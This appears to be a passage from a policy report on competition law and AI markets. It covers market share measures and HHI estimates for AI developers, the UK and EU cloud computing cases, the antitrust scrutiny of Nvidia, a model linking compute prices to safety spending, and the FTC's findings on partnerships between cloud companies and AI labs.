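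The authorities' general studies have the same gap. Choi and colleagues reviewed reports on foundation models by the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese authorities and observed that none had "systematically examined the interplay between competition and AI safety". They suggest that officials may regard safety as outside the traditional scope of competition law, or may be so concerned about their country's place in the international race that they prioritize making entry easier. The second explanation would be more troubling, because an authority that promotes entry to win a race has a reason not to ask whether the race affects safety.

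## What market data show about concentration among AI developers

After defining a market for AI models, a competition authority must still work out each firm's share, and no single source covers every way people use the models. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Thomas, a legal scholar at the University of Tübingen, considers turnover, token volume, model downloads and web traffic as measures, and argues that data covering the whole market in comparable units are hard to obtain.

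Thomas also distinguishes downloading a model from buying inference, paying someone else to run the model and return its answers. Running a downloaded model requires chips and engineers, so a small company that buys inference may not see downloading as an alternative. A hospital that cannot let patient records leave the building may have to download one. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are normally available only as inference.

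Whether a model is open-weight or closed affects who controls its price. Anyone with enough computing power can sell inference from an open-weight model if its licence allows. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. They found that more than 20 companies sold inference from some of the same open models. If the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised the price of its own service, customers could buy the same model elsewhere. A closed developer with as many users does not face that threat, so two developers with the same market share can differ in their power to raise prices.

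### Four measures, several leaders

Turnover measures what customers pay, so it suits a test of whether a price rise would be profitable. It leaves out people who use a chatbot free, companies that run a downloaded model themselves, and a developer's use of its own model inside a search engine or an office program. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's technology accounted for 69% of spending.

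Tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate, and most developers charge business customers by the token. Token volume measures how much work models do but not its value. A coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a lawyer's questions use in a month. Public figures on token volume come mainly from gateways, whose customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Many large companies instead buy directly from a developer or cloud provider.

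*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens in August 2026 on the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* puts their share at about 11% in April and 62% on August 22, but says one gateway should not be treated as the whole market. In June, venture capitalist Tunguz reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens attributed to named models on OpenRouter in one week, but remained a fraction of all inference.

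Individual firms also rank differently by spending than by tokens. *Open Weights vs Closed Weights*, an analysis of Vercel's data from June to August by the software vendor MindStudio, puts DeepSeek at 25.2% of tokens and Anthropic at 24.5%, but reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still receive the overwhelming majority of spending on inference. Prices explain much of the difference. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. If DeepSeek's tokens cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's, these shares imply that customers spend almost ten times as much on Anthropic's models as on DeepSeek's. Part of the spending on DeepSeek's models goes to other companies that host them.

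Download counts give yet another ranking because they exclude closed models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiled 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. According to *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Alibaba's Qwen models now have half of language-model downloads, while Meta's share has fallen from 30% to 5%. Downloads do not directly measure use, because one download may lead to millions of answers or none, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times.

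Web traffic covers the consumer chatbots that gateways miss. It counts visits to a site, so it leaves out phone apps, assistants inside other products and almost all use by companies' own software. Each visit counts the same, whether the user asks one question or works all day. OpenAI probably leads in consumer use. xAI alleged in its complaint that OpenAI's ChatGPT had at least 80% of the chatbot market in August 2025, though a plaintiff has an incentive to choose the measure that gives the highest share.

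The gaps in market data are largest for open-weight models. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise". It relies on figures from specialist hosting companies and OpenRouter because Lambert has not seen the large cloud providers break down usage by type of model.

### What the concentration index comes to

Published figures cover only some of the firms, but they are enough to put a lower limit on the HHI. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through their own software. If the three had equal shares, they alone would contribute 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580, to the HHI, and unequal shares would contribute more. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI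 company, and argues for investment in open-weight models, which the warning about concentration helps to support.

| What is counted | Known shares, % | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI, 2023, with OpenAI and Microsoft separate | 39, 30, 7 | At least 2,470 |
| The same spending, with OpenAI and Microsoft as one supplier | 69, 7 | At least 4,810 |
| US companies' use through their own software, September 2026 | Three firms, 88 together | At least 2,580 |
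| All tokens on Vercel's gateway, summer 2026 | 25.2, 24.5 | About 1,240 to 2,440 |
| Closed models' tokens on the same gateway | Anthropic, about 49 to 56 | At least 2,400 |
| Language-model downloads, October 2026 | 50, 5 | At least 2,525 |

The Vercel rows compare a wide market with a narrow one. In the wide market, the two named developers contribute about 1,240 points to the concentration index. The upper figure assumes that no other developer has a larger share than Anthropic. The 1,800 level in the US merger guidelines lies between the lower and upper limits, so the public data cannot show whether the wide market exceeds it. The narrow calculation assumes that closed models processed between 44% and 50% of the tokens, roughly their share in August and over the two months to August 22. On that assumption, Anthropic's share alone puts the index well above 1,800. Closed models are an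 imperfect but fairly close stand-in for the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that on September 1 closed models held the top four places in a widely used index of model performance and open models held the next four.

The 2023 rows differ by 2,340 points only because of how the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft is counted. The data cannot show whether the two companies were competitors or a single supplier at the time, so an authority would have to examine their contracts.

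### When the shares run out

Thomas argues that if an authority cannot measure all the market shares, the usual steps of defining the market, measuring shares and judging market power become a single analysis of competition. To judge a developer's power directly, the authority has to ask which of its customers would leave, for which products, and how quickly. The answers also determine the market's boundary, so defining the market first adds little. Thomas describes this as a shift from a form-based to an effects-based approach and calls for more empirical work, especially customer surveys.

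Demirer and colleagues' estimates show how difficult that work is. They used day-to-day price differences among companies hosting the same model, and found that a 1% price rise reduced a host's token volume by slightly more than 1%. A 5% rise would therefore reduce it by a little over 5%. At a 60% margin, a 5% rise is profitable as long as the host loses less than 7.7% of its volume, so the hypothetical monopolist test would make each host a market of its own. That is implausible when 20 others sell the same model. But the estimate measures how customers react within days, whereas the test concerns a lasting price rise. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences on demand.

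A survey could ask customers how they would respond to a lasting price increase, but people often predict their own switching badly. A competition authority can get better data than an outside researcher because it can compel developers, cloud providers and gateway operators to hand over their records. Those records would still not cover most use of downloaded models on companies' private computers.

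Thomas's solution has a drawback where the law relies on market-share thresholds, such as the EU's 25% limit for joint research. An analysis of effects might eventually clear two developers' safety project, but the developers could not check beforehand by adding their market shares.

Even a complete set of market shares might soon be out of date. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, observe that this year's shares may be a poor guide to next year's when products change every few months. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that shares can change abruptly because products are free, switching costs are low and people often use several services. He cites the entry of Grok and DeepSeek to show how vulnerable a dominant AI firm can be. The gateway data support the view that shares can change abruptly among business users. If xAI's figure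 is even roughly right, ChatGPT's lead among consumers has been more durable, because it still led almost three years after its launch.

Hovenkamp considers the gap between price and cost the technically better measure of market power, but hard to apply to digital products. Serving one more user may cost little, but the developer has to keep paying for new versions, and there is no workable way to include that expense in the margin. A high margin on each answer could mean that a developer is overcharging or that it is recovering the cost of training.

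### A dashboard instead of a share

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard of six indices: firms' market power, how easily newcomers enter and grow, innovation, "market mobility", customers' switching between suppliers, and access to "strategic inputs". Market mobility presumably means changes in firms' rank and share, and strategic inputs presumably means the chips, computing capacity, data and skilled staff that developers need. Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, would vary each index's weight by technology and over time.

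Much of the evidence for such a dashboard already exists. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks prices, models and developers. Its price index adjusts for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. The table combines the brief's findings with those of Demirer and colleagues.

| Aoki's index | Signs of competition in AI models | Signs of concentration |
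|---|---|---|
| Market power | Quality-adjusted prices fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 | Closed models cost about ten times as much as open ones with similar scores |
| Entry and scaling | Developers of language models for tasks such as coding rose from 9 to 47 in the same period | Only a few have reached the highest capability |
| Innovation | A leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months | Developers can limit their best models to selected customers |
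| Market mobility | Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025 | ChatGPT's lead among consumers has lasted |
| Switching | About half of firms used several models by mid-2025 | Most of those firms gave over 90% of their work to one model |
| Strategic inputs | Open models lower the cost of entry | A few companies supply most advanced chips and cloud capacity |

The market will look competitive to someone who gives the most weight to innovation and mobility, but fragile to someone who emphasizes inputs. Aoki's idea of changing the weights makes sense because the industry's main bottleneck may move from data to chips or electricity. But an authority that sets the weights after it starts looking at a particular firm could choose them to reach the result it wants.

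Vercel's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August, but an average can fall because customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its price. Demirer and colleagues found the reverse pattern earlier. The price of 2023's best level of performance had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025, but the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly constant because they kept moving to better models. Some of the recent decline does come from sellers cutting prices. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to gain share, and suggests that AI models may have just become a commodity. However, falling costs could produce much of the same decline without any reduction in margins. The OECD adds that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that a customer's total bill may still rise.

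### Natural monopoly or fast followers

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply all customers more cheaply than two or more firms could. AI development can become one because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million subscribers needs $10 from each to recover it, while one with 10 million needs $100. Korinek and Vipra called these economies of scale. They also identified economies of scope, because one model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code. In their April 2024 draft, they concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards concentration, but expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

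The November 2024 version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described "fierce competition" at the frontier and treated concentration as a possible future tendency. In the first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, but by the time of the revision 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. The two best models were so close that users in blind comparisons would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economies of scale remained, but investors were willing to pay for several training runs at once.

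*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online edition, gives a reason to expect this to last. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it about six months later costs far less. This is partly because developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently, and partly because capability follows a power law, so each further improvement requires multiplying the computing power used in training. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Reducing the error by 10% then takes about eight times as much compute, so a follower that accepts the slightly worse model spends about an eighth as much on compute.

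Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with social networks. Developers now improve models largely through practice on problems with checkable answers, so engineers who build good practice environments matter more than a large stock of user data. The two also argue that some market power can be useful because the prospect of profit attracts funding for innovation. They recommend that governments do nothing about concentration for now.

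Recent data support much of their case. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open AI, estimated in September 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. On the performance index, the best open model was three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. In software tasks, a lag of 4.4 months meant the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model could. Mozilla notes that the gap "resets every release cycle", so a September figure can be out of date by the next closed release.

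Korinek and Vipra's competitive market behind the frontier consists largely of the firms that Goldstein and Salib call fast followers. The two pairs disagree mainly about market definition, specifically whether a model a few months old constrains the price of the newest one. Goldstein and Salib place both models in a market for advanced AI, while Korinek and Vipra analyse the frontier separately.

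Customers' behaviour supports each view for different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, whereas people used much less capable models for translation and role-play. Until late 2025, open models had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens despite their far lower prices, so many customers evidently valued something that test scores did not measure. The 2026 gateway figures suggest that customers have become less reluctant to use open models. They do not prove that customers abandoned closed models, because customers may have used the open models for new work. Closed models' token volume on Vercel would have fallen between April and August 22 unless the gateway's total volume grew to about 2.3 times its April level.

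Goldstein and Salib study models separately from chips and cloud services, and acknowledge that this excludes one possible source of concentration, firms that own several of these businesses. The OECD sees such ownership and the concentration of inputs as lasting risks. If leading labs kept their best models for internal use or selected customers, rivals could also find it harder to follow them, because they would have fewer outputs and published methods to learn from.

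Falling prices would not settle the dispute either. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and whether training remains expensive. In the one called "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them. Price competition could then be intense even with very few firms.

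### How many rivals are close

In 2026, three or four firms appear to have the most capable AI models, with several others a few months behind. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the top firms. The OECD uses a looser definition and counts eight developers on what it calls the economic frontier, up from two about three years earlier. A model is on this frontier if no other performs better at its price, so a cheap model can qualify without approaching the best. The count of three or four is more reliable than any published market share, because anyone can test a released model while sales records are mostly private.

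The fact that a developer has close rivals does not prove that it releases its models early. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly updated its models shortly after a competitor took first place in a public ranking, including in August 2024, when Google DeepMind briefly overtook it. OpenAI may have cut its testing short to respond. It may also have held a finished model until a rival took the lead, in which case the testing could have been complete. Release dates and market shares would be the same in either case. Determining which happened would require internal records of when each model was ready and which planned tests had not yet been run when it was released.

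## How authorities have defined markets for cloud compute and AI chips

Frontier developers compete with one another, but most depend on the same few suppliers of computing power. The bottom layer of supply is accelerator chips, which carry out many calculations at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's are the most widely used. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own accelerators. Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which own the data centres and charge by use for processing, storage and networking, together called cloud infrastructure. Cloud companies and independent software firms also sell platforms, which are ready-made environments for building and running software. A finished model reaches customers through the developer's own service, a cloud company's catalogue or, if open-weight, a site such as Hugging Face.

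These layers complicate the hypothetical monopolist test. Suppose one company sold all cloud infrastructure and raised its price by 5%. A customer might switch to a platform run by an independent software firm, but that firm rents its infrastructure from the same monopolist and would probably pass on the increase, so the monopolist would still earn money from that customer. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reasoned this way in January 2025, when it provisionally put infrastructure and platforms in separate markets. Chips raise the same problem, because a lab that switches cloud companies over the price of Nvidia's chips will usually find that the new company uses them too.

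### Compute for AI as a separate market

The CMA also had to decide whether "accelerated compute", meaning cloud infrastructure built on accelerator chips, competes with standard infrastructure built on ordinary processors, and most of the evidence suggested that it does not. Customers use standard compute to run software and fetch data, and accelerated compute to train and run AI models. One developer said that it had used ordinary processors until its models became too complex. The CMA also cited an estimate that building a model on accelerators behind the state of the art would cost at least 33 times as much as on the best ones. With cost differences that large, a 5% price rise would lead almost no customers to switch. Customers with ordinary workloads do not switch to accelerated compute either, because it costs much more and is harder to set up.

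Suppliers could not easily switch between standard and accelerated compute. If they could, accelerated compute would probably not have remained scarce while standard compute had spare capacity. Cloud companies also recorded AI capacity separately in their internal documents. One company's papers on AI investment discussed only accelerators, although the company argued that ordinary processors could handle AI work. Another said that AI developers need much the same thing as other customers with very heavy computing tasks. If so, the market for accelerated compute includes some buyers outside AI, but that is no reason to merge it with standard compute.

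Based on the 33-fold estimate, the newest chips could even be a separate market for companies training frontier models. That would depend on which older chips they are compared with, since last year's accelerator is a much closer substitute than one from several generations ago. Authorities might have to decide this in a case against a chipmaker, though they did not need to in a study of ordinary cloud services.

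### The UK investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked for the UK investigation in October 2023. The CMA issued its final decision, summarised in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), on July 31, 2025. The decision covers two markets, infrastructure and platforms, each extending across the UK and the European Economic Area. The HHI in the last column is a range because it is calculated from published shares that are also ranges. Its upper end assumes that no other supplier is larger than Google.

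| Market, 2024 | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| Cloud platforms | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% | 525 to 1,800 |

Infrastructure is therefore above the 1,800 level in the US merger guidelines even at the bottom of the range, while platforms are probably below it. Amazon's infrastructure share had been 40–50% in 2023, so the leaders compete with each other. However, the CMA found that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to "egress fees", which cloud companies charge for moving data out, and to technical differences that force customers to rework their software. The low rate could also mean that customers are satisfied.

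The CMA also found that Microsoft weakens its rivals through software licensing. Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% too high. The 5% figure was illustrative, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

The CMA did not decide whether any company has market power over accelerated compute, the question most relevant to a frontier lab. It noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all strong in accelerated compute, and asked whether it was changing competition in ordinary cloud services. It concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter" that competition, though it expected AI to matter more over time. *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* (Portuese, 2025) criticised the provisional report for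 giving AI too little weight and warned that regulation might discourage AI companies from setting up in Britain. Portuese, a law professor who also consults for the economics firm Compass Lexecon, was right that the report left out the part of the industry that was changing fastest. But a fuller study of AI compute could as easily have strengthened the case for intervention as weakened it.

The investigation ended with a recommendation that the authority's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the authority to impose detailed rules on them. The board chose a softer approach, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) set out on March 31. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who are switching providers, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds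 at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The CMA saw no material progress from Microsoft on licensing. It planned to open a strategic market status investigation in May into Microsoft's business software, including its built-in AI assistants. The board gave itself six months to review the cloud measures and kept the option of formal action.

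### The EU designates Amazon and Microsoft

The European Commission took a more formal route under the Digital Markets Act. No cloud company had met the law's user thresholds. Individual cloud users are hard to count because most cloud business consists of contracts with companies (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). But the law also lets the Commission designate a gatekeeper on qualitative grounds, and on November 18, 2025, the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure. It opened a third into whether the law's obligations suit cloud services.

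The Commission considered each company's size, its customers' switching costs, and its ownership of related businesses, without defining a market. Kirkwood puts the global shares at about 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google, well below the 40% or so at which European courts have found dominance. In a conventional case about abuse of dominance, the Commission would have needed a narrower market or strong evidence of another kind.

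The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published in June, calls the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud. Both may have been right at the time, since businesses were adopting AI quickly. But the June announcement gives no figures on how much AI affects that choice. The Commission's final announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, dated December 8, 2026, makes the weaker claim that AI investment reinforces a dependence that already existed.

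The two companies have six months to comply. They must let customers move their data out continuously and in real time, and must not obstruct switching between software that runs on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other obligations were written with cloud computing in mind, and the third investigation is still open. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft objects to the Commission's omission of Google. That omission could matter particularly for AI because Google sells cloud compute, designs its own accelerators and develops frontier models.

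### Nvidia and the companies it buys

Whether Nvidia dominates its market depends partly on how an authority treats chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Google's accelerators are outside a market for GPUs sold to data centres, but inside a market for accelerated compute that labs can rent, where they limit what Nvidia can charge. The CMA counted both GPUs and cloud companies' own chips as accelerated compute. The European Commission used the narrower category of data-centre GPUs in 2024, when it examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs. It concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant worldwide in that category, but cleared the purchase because Run:ai was small and customers had other software options.

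The EU's General Court is now considering whether the Commission had jurisdiction to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Merger Regulation applies to deals above certain levels of turnover, and Run:ai's sales were too small. Italy, which can call in some smaller deals under its own law, had asked the Commission to take the case. Nvidia argues that the Commission should not have accepted. The court is due to rule on December 16, 2026.

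The ruling will affect a much larger deal, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which was announced in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million developers as users, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). But the EU's turnover test does not depend on price or popularity. Even under its lowest thresholds, at least two of the companies involved must each have more than €100 million in annual EU sales.

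European debate about the deal therefore starts with who may review it. The case for a review is that a site can be central to open-weight AI while earning little. The case against is that companies need to know before they sign which authorities can review a deal, and this is hard to predict when a single country can refer it. If Nvidia wins in court, referrals like the one that brought the Run:ai deal to the European Commission will be restricted or ended. National authorities with their own powers could still act.

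In the United States, Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not these questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). As of late October, the department had not publicly issued a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth review.

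Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, so combining them adds little or nothing to the HHI in either market. The department would instead have to show that Nvidia could use the site against rivals, for instance by making models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's. It would also have to define a market for sharing open-weight models. Developers can post a model on their own websites or in a cloud company's catalogue, but users go where most models already are. Much of what the site offers is free, so the test would again have to rely on quality rather than price. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chips and clouds.

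*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face review runs alongside a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider practices. That investigation began under President Biden. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, describes the investigation's scope. Officials have examined the Run:ai purchase, the purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers, and a licensing and hiring deal with the chip company Groq. They are also exploring whether Nvidia offered customers more chips on condition that they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. None of this establishes that Nvidia broke the law.

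The last allegation illustrates how a chip seller could exercise market power without raising its prices, by deciding how many chips each buyer gets when supply is scarce. A lab that can't get the chips it wants is in much the same position as one facing a higher price, but a test based on list prices would not detect this kind of power.

The FTC is also reportedly looking into Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to chipmakers. Some AI servers pair their accelerators with ordinary processors that use Arm's designs. The relevant market might be the licensing of processor designs, which is upstream of the market for chips. Its boundary would depend on whether chipmakers could switch to another design, such as the open standard RISC-V, without losing the software written for Arm's.

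### What the price of compute does to safety

AI safety is almost absent from these cases. The CMA's summary of its final decision and the European Commission's announcements of June and December 2026 do not mention it. The questions that Reuters attributed to the Justice Department concern competitors. Authorities did consider resilience, such as whether hospitals and banks can keep working when a cloud fails, but this is separate from how carefully a lab tests its models. Any effect on safety spending therefore has to be inferred from economics.

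Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of compute affects the risk of a disaster. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends *X*ₚ units on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it achieves

performance *p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β* and safety *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

Here *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents *α* and *β* determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. The important parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is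 a disaster, in which case nobody receives it and every developer suffers a loss.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that *s* is proportional to *X*ₛ^*α* *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*). If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 91.5% if *θ* = 0.5, but lowers it to about 88.3% if *θ* = 1.5, despite the extra safety spending. In the full model, developers also adjust how they divide their compute, but the threshold is the same. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

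Expensive compute can therefore reduce safety spending and still reduce risk, because the labs also build less capable models. A change in safety spending alone doesn't show whether risk has risen or fallen. The effect on risk depends on *θ*, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate for any real system. It probably differs between kinds of safety. Customers avoid self-driving cars that crash, so performance and safety improve together in that market, and *θ* may be low or even negative. A model capable enough in biology to help make a pathogen needs safeguards that a weaker model doesn't, which suggests a higher *θ* for misuse.

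The result changes when a cloud company gives only one lab a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount can make disaster more likely unless *θ* is fairly low. A very large one makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab no longer fears being overtaken and can spend its cheap compute on safety. This matters for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which can favour their own models or a partner's. A modest advantage for the in-house lab might leave its rivals close enough to keep racing and give them a reason to cut corners.

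It is also unclear which lab should get the discount. If one lab thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more worried lab. But if the labs disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because it is more tempted to cut corners when it is behind, and being ahead reduces that temptation.

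These results come from a simple model in which two developers each choose once, at the same time. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values instead of proving them. The developers buy only compute, though safety research also needs skilled people. The prize for winning is fixed, so a better model benefits a developer only by improving its chance of winning. If developers also value capability for itself, even a very large discount might not make the favoured developer safe. No developer can enter or leave the race, which is a serious limitation for antitrust because remedies often aim to bring in new competitors. Cheaper compute might leave each existing developer's choices much the same but add several developers, each able to cause a disaster.

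In the model, the person setting the price wants safety, whereas a cloud or chip company wants profit. A supplier with market power could require every buyer to test its AI models or secure their parameters, and labs with no alternative would have to agree. In a competitive cloud market, they could switch to a supplier with fewer requirements. But even a supplier that could impose such conditions has little reason to turn away a customer, because much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people other than the lab and its supplier. If the supplier also sells its own AI models, it may be tempted to write conditions that its rivals find hardest to meet. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab promises a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. A government that paid for the discount would then be buying safety directly, provided someone could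 verify that the lab kept its promise.

The cloud remedies so far are unlikely to change the price of AI compute much. The British measures concern data transfers and connections between clouds, and the planned case on Microsoft concerns software licences. The EU's portability rules might help a lab bargain for a lower price, though labs already committed to years of cloud spending would benefit slowly. If prices do fall, neither set of remedies requires a lab to spend the savings on testing instead of a larger training run.

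The remedies may have a more direct effect on security. Customers told the CMA that linking several clouds creates more points of failure, including security risks. A lab that runs its best model on two clouds has to protect the parameters on both, though it can more easily leave a provider with weak security.

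## How authorities have judged partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. All three investors supply compute to the labs they fund and also build their own AI models. None of them bought a lab outright, so an authority must first decide whether the investor has gained enough influence for the deal to count as a merger. It must also decide whether to count the investor and the lab as one competitor or two when it adds up market shares.

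Suppose a cloud company's own chatbot has 15% of a market and its partner lab has 35%. Two other developers have 27% and 20%, and a start-up has 3%. The HHI is 2,588 if the partners count as separate firms and 3,638 if they count as one firm with 50%, because combining them adds 2 × 15 × 35 = 1,050 points.

The choice also affects later deals. Suppose the cloud company buys the start-up. If US agencies treat the partners as separate firms, the HHI rises by 2 × 15 × 3 = 90 points, which is just too little for them to presume the purchase unlawful. If they treat the partners as one firm, it rises by 2 × 50 × 3 = 300 points, and the presumption applies.

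Economists use an intermediate measure for an investor that shares in a competitor's profits but has no say in its decisions. They multiply the investor's share of the profits by both firms' market shares, so a 25% stake in the lab would add 0.25 × 15 × 35, or about 131 points. The investor competes slightly less hard because it gets back part of what it loses to the lab, while the lab competes as before. An authority has to read the contracts to tell whether a partnership is closer to 131 points or to 1,050.

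### What the FTC staff found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions and hand over documents about their partnerships. It used a power to study industries that doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September, and a year after issuing the orders the FTC published its staff's findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report does not define an antitrust market or judge whether anyone acted illegally. To protect confidential information, it often omits which partnership a contract term came from. The amounts in the table come from press reports and company statements.

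| Partnership | Investment | Lab's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as cloud revenue, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic committed to spend more with Google than Google invested in it. One cloud company reasoned that its risk was small because, if the lab failed, the company could use the equipment itself or rent it to others.

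The investors also received shares of revenue and either equity or a right to profits. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, and Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Rights of control varied. At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit until July 2024. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own developer service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

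The staff named three concerns. First, the partnerships might concentrate skilled staff in a few firms, and cloud companies might favour their partners when compute is scarce. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing capacity. Second, spending commitments and exclusive terms might make it hard for a lab to change suppliers. Third, the cloud companies could see information that other competitors could not, including the labs' revenue, customer numbers and technical methods. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

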